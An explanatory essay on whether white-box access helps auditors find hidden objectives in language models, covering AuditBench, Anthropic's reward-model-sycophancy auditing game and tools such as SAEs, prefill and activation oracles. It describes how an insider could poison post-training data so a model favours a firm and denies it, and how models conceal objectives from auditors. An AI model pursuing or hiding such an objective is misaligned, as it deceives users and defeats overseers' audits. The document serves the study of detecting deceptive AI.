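# Whether white-box access changes how hidden-objective auditing scales with capability

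## Hidden-objective audits, black-box and white-box access, and what scaling means

A hidden-objective audit tries to find out whether an AI model pursues a goal it does not disclose. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They learn their behaviour from examples, so an auditor has to infer their goals and can't look them up in source code. An auditor with black-box access sees only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. White-box access also lets the auditor read or change the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). It is not settled whether white-box access becomes more or less valuable as auditors and the models they audit grow more capable.

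A hidden objective here means a goal or bias that shapes a model's behavior and that the model does not disclose when asked. If a chatbot flatters everyone but admits this when asked, the flattery is a fault but not a hidden objective. Hidden objectives could arise by accident, when training rewards the wrong thing, or someone could instill them deliberately. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its "principal", without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

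### How an insider could plant a hidden objective

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text, much of it public. Post-training uses smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant. An outsider can try to corrupt pre-training by placing text on public websites, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe this as a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes someone inside the company, although an outsider might still nudge a model through ordinary users' ratings of its answers.

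An insider may also be able to study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies likely vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data. The insiders they consider include recruits of foreign intelligence services, people with a political cause or a grievance, engineers with hands-on access to training, and executives who can override security controls. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely and a nation-state attack as more likely, though the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

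Suppose an engineer wants a company's assistant to favour a shipping firm, Halden Freight. The engineer adds a few thousand conversations to the post-training data in which users ask about logistics and the assistant finds reasons to recommend Halden. To keep the bias narrow, the engineer also adds conversations on other subjects in which the assistant behaves normally. The engineer then adds conversations in which someone asks about commercial bias and the assistant denies having any. Training on this mixture pushes the model towards all three behaviours at once.

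The company might catch the engineer by searching the data for "Halden". That works against a crude attack, but Banerjee and Aarne point to two subtler ones. In the first, Phantom Transfer, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. In the second, "inductive backdoors", a model learns a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from data that need not contain either. Because checks on the data can fail, the finished model needs an audit as well.

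Forethought, a research group that studies the risk of AI-enabled power grabs, guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Its rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, warned that this could change as models became better at keeping secrets. A few months later, Lamerton and Roger (2026) reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box methods could not reliably tell their secretly loyal models from ordinary ones unless the auditor already knew which politician the models favoured.

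### The parts of an audit

Every audit has an auditor (the person, team or AI agent that investigates), a target (the model under investigation) and a budget. Measuring an audit's performance also requires a rule for success. To know whether an auditor was right, researchers usually use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known fault.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. In their main audits, the auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model running as an agent that chooses its own next step. The target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, with one of 14 implanted behaviours. The auditor may write 25,000 tokens (word fragments), not counting tool output. It then submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the implanted behaviour. The success rate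 for each combination of target and tools comes from 16 runs.

That success rate depends on the whole experimental setup. An auditor is more likely to succeed with ten guesses than with one, and if a single correct guess counts as success, the nine wrong ones aren't penalized. A company auditing its own new model has no answer key, and the model may not have a hidden objective at all. Success rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, which makes it difficult to infer a trend from them.

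### Black-box tools

Interrogation is ordinary conversation with the target. The auditor can ask the Halden model directly whether it favours any company, and will get a denial. The auditor can also ask for a comparison of carriers thirty times in different words and count how often the model recommends each one, or write a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that gives the model an unusual role.

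Prefill means forcing the target's answer to begin with words the auditor chose. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, illustrates it with a quiz question about the Greek name for the Sun, where the answer already starts "The best answer is (" and the model supplies the rest. An auditor might start the Halden model's answer with "The company I have been taught to recommend is". The model continues from there, past the point where it would normally begin its denial. The auditor still has to check the result, because a model with no such training may also complete the sentence by naming a company.

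User persona sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Chat software inserts markers to show whose turn is beginning, and the auditor supplies the one that opens the user's turn. The method can work because concealment training taught the model to keep a secret when writing as the assistant, but may not have changed what it writes as the user. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that a model trained to please the scoring system used in its own training sometimes, when writing as the user, asked directly about the behaviour it concealed as the assistant. The Halden model might write a message from a warehouse manager asking why the assistant keeps bringing up the same carrier.

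In raw text completion, the auditor supplies text without the chat format's system, user or assistant roles, and the target continues it. In one of their quick tests, Sheshadri and colleagues supplied only the word "Dear" and collected fifty continuations. Such a letter could drift towards subjects the recent training emphasised, and in the invented case some letters might concern freight contracts.

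An auditor can use these methods by hand, one prompt at a time, or through a scaffolded tool, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The version in *AuditBench* produces 20 or 100 prompts per call and accepts a hint such as "try questions about logistics". Petri, another automated black-box tool, expands short instructions into long test conversations and scores what happens.

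### White-box tools

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers, for every token. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation into scores for possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that final step early, to an activation from a middle layer. If *h* is the middle-layer activation and *U* is the matrix the model uses for its final step, the lens shows the tokens with the highest scores in *U* × *h*. With the Halden model, "Halden" might rank near the top halfway through the stack even though the finished answer names nobody. Sheshadri and colleagues kept only positions where the early prediction differed strongly from the final one, because there the lens adds information to the visible text.

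A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to split an activation into features, each meant to stand for one concept. It needs far more features than an activation has numbers because, according to a widely held hypothesis, models store many overlapping concepts in the same numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the SAE finds a large set of directions and represents each activation as a combination of just a few. In symbols, *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction, each *f* is the strength of the matching feature, and nearly all the *f*s are zero. People or models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature labeled "sponsored content" is active while the target compares carriers, the auditor has a reason to investigate further, but not enough evidence to conclude that the target has a hidden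 objective.

Steering vectors change activations instead of reading them. The auditor runs the target on an honest answer and a deceptive one, then subtracts the deceptive activation from the honest one. The resulting vector *v* roughly represents the difference between honesty and deception. Adding a multiple of it at every token, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, pushes the model towards honesty. The auditor can then put the same question about carriers to the ordinary and steered models and compare the replies. The auditor also has to tune *α*. In *AuditBench*, larger values brought out more evidence of the implanted behaviour but made the text less coherent.

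An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target model trained to play a guessing game in which it hints at the word "tree" but never writes it. The auditor runs the target on a prompt, inserts the resulting activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's input, and asks in plain English what the secret word is. The oracle answers "tree" in this example, but across twenty such models with different words, it was right only 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

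A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without needing a question from the auditor. One model turns an activation into text, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit" before it got there. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the explanations can be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can easily catch that kind of error by reading the conversation, but a false statement about the model's motive may be harder to catch.

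### Who has which access

Black-box methods require very different degrees of control over the model. Anyone with an account can question a public chatbot, but prefill, raw completion and user persona sampling require control over the exact format of the model's input, and many public interfaces withhold some or all of that control. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, prefilling either model returns an error. *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 28 September 2026 as the shut-off date for the company's older text-completion models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002.

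An auditor with a model's weights also has full control over sampling. If an experiment compares that auditor with one restricted to ordinary chat, part of any benefit may come from prefill, which doesn't require access to activations. A fair experiment would compare white-box tools with the best set of black-box tools, including all the sampling access those tools need.

Access to training data is separate from access to weights, since an auditor could have either without the other. Forethought distinguishes the two in its research plans. One plan assumes that a company audits its models with both black-box and white-box methods and keeps tamper-proof records of everything it trained on, while another assumes the same audits without the records. An experiment that gives one group of auditors both the weights and the data, and the other group neither, wouldn't show which of them helped.

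### What it means for access to change scaling

Let *a* stand for the capability of the auditor and *t* for the capability of the target. Let W(*a*,*t*) be the share of audits that succeed with white-box tools, and B(*a*,*t*) the share that succeed with the best black-box tools, under the same budget and the same rule for success. The white-box advantage is then

W(*a*,*t*) − B(*a*,*t*).

White-box access can make an auditor perform worse. A perfect auditor would ignore a useless tool, but a real one may spend its budget following up misleading output, or may do worse with activations than with a good scaffolded prompting tool.

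Access changes how auditing scales only if this difference moves as *a* or *t* moves. For the auditor's side, the quantity to measure is

[W(*a*₂,*t*) − B(*a*₂,*t*)] − [W(*a*₁,*t*) − B(*a*₁,*t*)],

where *a*₁ is a weaker auditor and *a*₂ a stronger one. That takes four success rates on the same targets. An experiment with one auditor supplies two of them. If it finds a gap of 20 points, the gap for a stronger auditor could be 5 points or 40, and nothing in the data favours either. Nor is it enough to show that white-box auditors improve with capability, since black-box auditors may improve just as fast.

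The same test applies on the target's side, with two targets and a fixed auditor, but it is harder to run because researchers can't vary capability alone. In practice they swap one model for another, and the two often differ in size, training and age as well. The hidden objective also has to be equally strong and equally well concealed in both targets, or the comparison will reflect differences in how the researchers planted it.

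Even with all four rates in hand, the answer can depend on the measure. The figures below are invented.

| Auditor | Best black-box tools | White-box tools | Advantage in percentage points | Advantage in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Strong | 85% | 93% | 8 | 0.85 |

The advantage of white-box tools shrinks in percentage points as the auditor improves, but grows slightly in log-odds, defined as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a success rate *p*. The two measures differ because success cannot exceed 100%. An auditor that succeeds 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points, whereas log-odds have no upper limit and give more weight to improvements near 100%. The proportional reduction in failures is also larger for the stronger auditor. White-box tools cut the weak auditor's failures by a ninth, from 90% to 80%, and the strong auditor's by more than half, from 15%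 to 7%.

The right measure depends on the decision. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more compromised models it would catch per hundred. Someone asking whether skill and access reinforce each other has reason to prefer log-odds, which do not force the advantage towards zero when both auditors do well. Readers can calculate either measure if all four raw rates are published.

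Changes of this size would also be hard to detect. With 100 independent audits for each of the four invented rates, the standard error on the change from 10 points to 8 would be about 6.7 points, more than three times the change. Reducing the standard error to one point would take roughly 4,400 audits per rate.

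## Why seeing inside a model might matter more or less as models improve

The debate over auditors' access began with the simpler question of whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that it is not. Some later writers expect their reasons to become stronger as models improve, and others expect them to become weaker.

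### The 2024 case for white-box access

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models mostly worked by questioning them. Casper and colleagues objected that a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. An auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which ones matter, so the audit tends to miss problems the auditor didn't think of. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. A finite set of questions can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions.

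With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether suppressed abilities return. Interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal workings, can help show what information it holds. The paper's example is a model that panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

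Most of the paper's argument concerns failures in general, and some of the best-established attacks it cites were on image models, where gradients are easier to use than they are with text. It compares kinds of access rather than weaker and stronger models. The paper acknowledges that thorough analysis of a model's computations remained an open challenge beyond simple tasks. Apollo Research (2024), an evaluation organisation where three of the co-authors worked, also argued in a post of the same title that rigorous safety evaluations should include white-box techniques.

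Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, asked instead what minimum access auditors should have, and settled on black-box access. It protects trade secrets, costs less and lets an auditor definitively attribute the observed behaviour to the system, whereas they consider other kinds of evidence less conclusive. They did not think it always sufficient, because a black-box audit can't, for instance, reveal what a developer intended, which matters if an insider planted the objective. On scaling, they note that a black-box test works on any system, however its makers built it. An auditor can therefore reuse it on the next model, whereas many white-box tools need retraining.

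Policy writers have mostly built on the 2024 argument. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) argued that inspecting internals could reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how a company deploys the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, tried to specify the "appropriate" access called for, but not defined, in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They matched black-box access to the code's phrase "best practice", partial access to internals to "the state of the art", and full white-box access to "more innovative" processes. Outside evaluators often still get only black-box access, and only for a short time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

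The same paper suggests that full access might suit models with step changes in capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects access to internals to become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis. There are reasonable arguments for and against this forecast about scaling.

### If auditors get stronger

Black-box auditing consists of writing prompts, reading replies and noticing what is odd about them. Language models get a lot of practice at reading and writing text but very little at interpreting lists of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, so on this view a better language model is almost automatically a better black-box auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues saw plenty of room for improvement in the agent they used for *AuditBench*. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. For the invented Halden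 model, an example would be starting the answer with "Here is a comparison of carriers", which would reveal nothing. They think the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable.

That wouldn't necessarily raise the best black-box success rate, however, because a scaffolded tool already writes the varied prompts that a weak auditor doesn't. A stronger auditor with the plain tool might only match the weak one with the scaffolded tool. For black-box audits to gain most, stronger auditors would also have to write better prompts than the scaffold does, or draw better conclusions from the responses.

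More capable auditors may well draw better conclusions from transcripts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that a capable model predicted the effect of changes to a prompt as well from the transcript alone as with activation-reading tools. The tools' outputs mostly described things already visible in the transcript and almost never included causal claims. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, because they give evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. They also note that most of the behaviours they studied were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. A transcript is likely to be less informative when the target model is hiding something.

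White-box audits might gain the most as models improve, because current auditors use the tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found raw white-box output too long and noisy for their agent and had to filter it in several stages. Even then, the agent missed good clues. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE tool returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have guessed from those features what to test next.

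Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also call for judgement. The text they produce can be wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read it for recurring themes. A strong auditor could search and cluster such text across thousands of activations, which would take a person far too long. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) imagines a data centre full of automated researchers inspecting every SAE feature. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is mostly sceptical that the field will produce reliable safeguards, but he says he can't reason well about that scenario.

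Part of any such gain could be misleading. If white-box tools currently distract auditors from good black-box tools, the white-box advantage should rise towards zero from below as auditors learn to ignore the distraction, even if the white-box tools are useless. Only a rise above zero would show that better auditors were finding something useful in them.

There may also be little more for a stronger auditor to find in a white-box tool's output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that existing oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that improved training made them much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. If an oracle's answer omits the relevant fact, a stronger auditor can't recover it from that answer. And once a tool turns activations into English, using it takes much the same skill as reading the target's own replies,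 so there is less reason to expect stronger auditors to gain more from one than the other.

### If targets get stronger

Nanda also sets out the best-known argument for expecting black-box audits to become less effective as models improve, an argument he used to accept. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its auditors want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. A weak model might deny favouring Halden Freight thirty times and then admit it, while a strong one could deny it every time and might also recognise the audit as a test. Asking the model what it believes works only if it answers honestly. An NLA is rewarded in training for accurate reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest it may report honestly even when the target model would not.

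A commenter on Nanda's post added that companies put far more effort into polishing the outputs of commercial models than researchers do with model organisms, so black-box methods may look better in the laboratory than they would in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that white-box tools may look better on model organisms than on a model whose fault arose more diffusely, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. Both concerns seem right to some degree, so a trend found in model organisms can't be assumed to hold for commercial models.

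Nanda now calls the argument that models can fake their outputs an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability also fails. SAEs and similar tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Besides asking the model directly, black-box auditors can question many copies of it separately and compare the answers, or edit its written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test. Both methods have limits. For example, identical copies may settle on the same lie without communicating.

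Another problem with the idea that a model's internals still hold what it conceals is that activations reflect only what the model is computing at the time. The weights always store the preference for Halden, but if the conversation is about poetry, the activations may contain no trace of it. An auditor who reads activations still needs a prompt that triggers the objective, so anything that makes such prompts harder to find will hurt white-box audits too.

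Others expect white-box audits to lose effectiveness faster. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it could widen as models scale. White-box tools also take more compute to train for larger models. Karvonen and colleagues used 10 chip-hours to train an activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer chip for a model with 70 billion. NLAs need much more compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 576 chip-hours for the main phase of training one for a 27-billion-parameter model. The finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million tokens of explanation. As models take on longer tasks, an auditor with a fixed budget can inspect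 a smaller share of what they do.

Cost seems the weaker half of this argument. Ninety chip-hours is trivial for a company that trains large models, and Nanda expects developers to be able to afford to retrain tools such as SAEs when a model changes substantially. He is more worried about completeness. It is unclear whether an auditor would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out deception. A planted objective could be in the part the auditor doesn't understand, and in a larger model the same percentage leaves more unexplained.

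More capable models may also be better at describing themselves, which would make some white-box work unnecessary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But when a model is hiding an objective, better self-knowledge helps a black-box auditor only if a technique such as prefill or user persona sampling gets past the concealment. Greater capability could improve both the target's knowledge of its objective and its ability to conceal it, and the effect on black-box audits depends on which improves faster.

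### Interpreters made from a copy of the target

Researchers can build a language-model interpreter from the target itself, so the interpreter should improve as the target does. Karvonen and colleagues train each activation oracle from the same base model as its targets, and both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the target.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests the "privileged access hypothesis" that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The experiments supported this even when the other model was more capable, and explainers did better the more closely they resembled the target. This is a reason to use a copy of the target as the explainer and not simply the strongest model available, but the results don't show whether the copy would improve fast enough to keep up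 as the target becomes more complicated.

A copy of a deceptive model might also inherit its habit of concealment, although the reward for accurate reconstruction should counteract this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also typically start their NLAs for the largest models from earlier training snapshots, which might predate a planted objective. It seems harder to fix the problem that the part of an NLA that writes the explanation is itself a black box, and could infer things that the activation does not contain. A more capable interpreter would presumably be better both at finding a real motive and at inventing a plausible one. Some information may also be hard to put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to state the trigger even though other white-box methods can detect it.

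### The LessWrong exchange on AuditBench

*AuditBench*, the first large comparison of auditing tools, found in its main results that white-box tools did not beat the best black-box ones. Sheshadri and colleagues posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss new work, and one commenter was surprised by the result. The researchers had trained their target models to resist confessing under black-box questioning but had done nothing comparable against white-box tools. The commenter had thought this slightly unfair to the black-box side, yet the training seemed to weaken both kinds of tool about equally. The commenter took this as meaningful evidence against using interpretability for auditing, at least in its "top-down" form, which looks for high-level concepts without working out the detailed mechanism. The commenter still thought such methods were fairly likely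 to help detect coherent misalignment, but knew of no strong empirical evidence of this.

Another commenter agreed about the direction but distinguished today's best white-box methods from white-box methods in general. The commenter argued that the category is extremely broad and little explored, and that much better white-box and black-box methods may exist. On this reading, the results are evidence mainly against the tools that *AuditBench* tested. But the commenter added that researchers have already put considerable effort into roughly this type of work, and if it has produced little, that is some reason to expect less from the next attempt.

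The second reading seems the better guide to scaling, since new tools could change the white-box success rate for every auditor and target. But the first commenter's observation partly weakens one of the arguments about stronger targets. If training a model to conceal something in its outputs also makes its internals less informative, there is less reason to expect white-box audits to keep working when black-box audits fail. The observation only partly weakens the argument because a model that researchers trained to conceal something may differ from one capable enough to conceal things by its own reasoning.

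A third comment supports the case for black-box auditing. The commenter, who had talked with the researchers, said plain questioning did so well because the auditor was allowed a generous ten guesses and because the training against confession had failed on some behaviours. The commenter added that hiding a behaviour is also hard when the target faces unfamiliar inputs and prefilled responses. More capable targets might overcome that difficulty, but they would have to do so in every format an auditor can think of.

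Each of the four predictions below concerns relative change, so a general rise or fall in audit success would not decide between them.

| What gets stronger | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Black-box audits gain more | Success with the best scaffolded tools levels off well short of 100%, while white-box success keeps rising |
| Auditor | White-box audits gain more | Stronger auditors do no better with the same white-box output, or improve just as much without it |
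| Target | Black-box audits lose more | Black-box success falls no faster than white-box success |
| Target | White-box audits lose more | White-box success holds up at least as well as black-box success, with tools rebuilt for each target |

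## One hidden objective audited first by people and then by AI agents

Testing any of these predictions requires auditors of different strength to work on the same target. The closest thing to such a test began in March 2025, when Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the same model to AI agents, and another group built an openly available copy of it.

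### How the researchers built the target

The target began as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Companies train such assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate human judgement and scores the assistant's answers. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well, so it could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers made up 52 such mistakes and called them biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette, and lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

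To teach the model that the biases existed, the researchers first trained it on a large number of documents they had generated to look like ordinary pre-training text, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, say the documents concerned a fictitious University of Oxford paper that catalogued all 52 biases. This training didn't make the model act on the information. In a further phase, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

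With only that training, the model readily admitted that it was pursuing a high score, so its objective wasn't hidden. The researchers therefore also trained it never to give the reason for its behaviour. They did this partly by teaching it that reward models punish such admissions, which made concealment part of pursuing a high score.

The main evidence that the model has a single objective is that it also exploited the five biases that the second phase left out. Habits learned one at a time shouldn't spread to new biases, because the only thing connecting chocolate, doctors and the naming of Python variables is the belief that reward models care about them. Putting chocolate in omelettes is not enough to show a single objective, since a model with 47 separate habits would do it too.

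*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. The model reads several news articles, one of which reveals that reward models prefer, say, bullet points, and then answers a question about a different article. In the control version, the preference belongs to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over those of others grew by 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but habit can't explain it, because the model had only just read about the preference.

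One commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong post gave a more deflationary account, in which the model follows odd, detailed instructions roughly as any model would, except that it has memorised them. An auditor's job would be much the same either way, because a single cause would still explain behaviours that look unrelated.

### The blind game

The four teams first investigated the model freely, knowing nothing about how the researchers had trained it. The organisers then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and list the biases.

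Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, these three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only black-box access through an API (a programming interface) and failed despite extensive efforts. Anthropic calls the training data crucial and attributes the fourth team's failure to not having it. But that team also lacked the weights, so we can't tell from this result alone which of them it needed.

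There is very little evidence even for the combined effect. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. The teams may also have differed in skill. A LessWrong commenter who had applied to join the fourth team doubted that it was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules.

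The winners' methods do support Anthropic's explanation. All three found the small part of the training data that discussed reward model biases, and could then read the full list in the documents or ask the model to list them. The model had learned to conceal its objective, but it would still describe the supposed biases behind that objective if an auditor knew to ask about them.

The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features they activated. One feature responded most strongly to training texts about reward model biases. At first this astonished the organisers, because it looked as though the SAE had extracted information that was represented inside the model but kept out of its answers.

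They then used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query's. The search found the incriminating documents just as well without using the model, because the sentence and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems.

The 90-minute win is therefore poor evidence that white-box access helps by itself. The team read activations, but it understood the feature by looking at training texts, and the SAE was trained on data that included the synthetic documents. In the invented Halden Freight case, the training data would contain thousands of conversations about shipping and no document explaining why the assistant should favour one company. A search for "concerning behaviors" would probably miss these conversations. Anthropic also warns against expecting a small set of documents to fully explain a real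 model's faults.

### What prefill, personas and SAEs revealed

Some black-box methods revealed part of the objective. When asked to rate itself on various traits, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, which was a relevant clue but didn't identify the target of the sycophancy. Prefill produced a better clue. When auditors began the answer as a private scratchpad listing things not to mention, the model sometimes added that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

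After the game, researchers who knew the answer studied eight techniques more systematically. User persona sampling rarely exposed the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues give the original rates as 1.2% of samples for this technique and 11.4% for a variant they call third-person sampling, in which the auditor writes the start of a statement about the assistant and the model completes it. For example, the auditor might write that the assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes and leave the model to fill in the root cause.

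Low rates are less of an obstacle than they look. If each sample reveals the objective independently with probability *p*, an auditor needs about

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 25 samples with the third-person method and 250 with the user persona. An AI agent can read 250 short texts quickly. It's harder to notice the one that matters without knowing what to look for, and a stronger auditor might well do better at that.

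These rates probably overstate how well black-box methods work. One of the researchers wrote on LessWrong that the model revealed information about the biases in 2.4% of samples even from an empty prompt, twice the rate for the user persona. The researcher called this purely an artefact of the training, and expected the rate to fall to about zero if the documents had been mixed into the original pre-training. The documents gave the model sentences about AI systems exploiting reward models, which it could use to state its motive whenever its concealment failed. A model that learned the same tendency through rewards alone might not have such sentences to draw on.

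SAEs could help explain a behaviour in a way that searching the data could not. If an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette, a semantic search for the recipe returns more recipes. Anthropic found that the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model biases, alongside the expected ones about cooking. Turning the bias features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence for white-box tools than the 90-minute win, because it connects a particular behaviour to a motive and tests the connection. But the people who ran the test already knew the motive, and their SAE had still learned from the documents. Anthropic itself concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

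### The same game with AI agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for a large experiment. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built AI agents partly to avoid these problems. An agent can start afresh hundreds of times, so researchers can compare its average results with and without a particular tool.

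Their investigator agent had tools for talking to the target, searching its training data and reading its activations. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* describes these as similar to the human teams' tools. Working alone, the agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis, and it sometimes lost track of its findings during a long investigation. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised the success rate to 42%.

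Much of that improvement could come from having more attempts. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43% of the time. Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describe an outer agent that started from ten reports. Ten independent runs would include a success about 75% of the time. If the 42% came from that arrangement, either the outer agent often failed to recognise a correct report among wrong ones, or the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

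Anthropic says interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Boyer interprets the results as showing that an agent needed at least one of the two, so conversation alone seems to have achieved little. The SAE that worked had learned from the same data as the target, so the results don't mean that white-box access can substitute for training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed when given an SAE trained without the synthetic documents.

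The likely reason is that an SAE learns its features from its own training texts, and is unlikely to learn one for an idea that rarely appears in them. An SAE that has never processed a text about biased reward models may have to represent the target's activations with features for topics such as chocolate and recipes. The auditor then learns that the model is representing chocolate, which was already obvious from the omelette example. Even if some feature responds to the hidden motive, none of the texts used to label it will mention biased reward models.

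A company auditing its own model could train an SAE on all its data, including whatever an insider had added, but that would still be an audit with data access. Boyer also notes that the agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on the pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data together. The target and its weights were the same, so changing the data behind a white-box tool was apparently enough to change the result greatly.

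Anthropic's other two agents worked by conversation and did well, but on easier problems. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had already described to it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from ordinary ones. The other held hundreds of conversations with models and uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts it flagged. Those ten behaviours were written into system prompts, and according to Boyer the agent sometimes found them by extracting the instructions, which isn't possible when an objective is trained into the weights.

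### An open copy on a larger model

In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the target on Llama 3.3 70B. They used the original synthetic documents but replaced the later reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair. The preferred answers exploited many of the supposed biases and the others exploited few. They used further pairs to train the model to conceal its motive when Claude, acting as an interrogator, tried to extract it.

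The Llama model also exploited biases left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of habits. But the case for a single objective is weaker than it was for Haiku, because in the test with news articles the Llama model favoured reward models' preferences only slightly more than other people's, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

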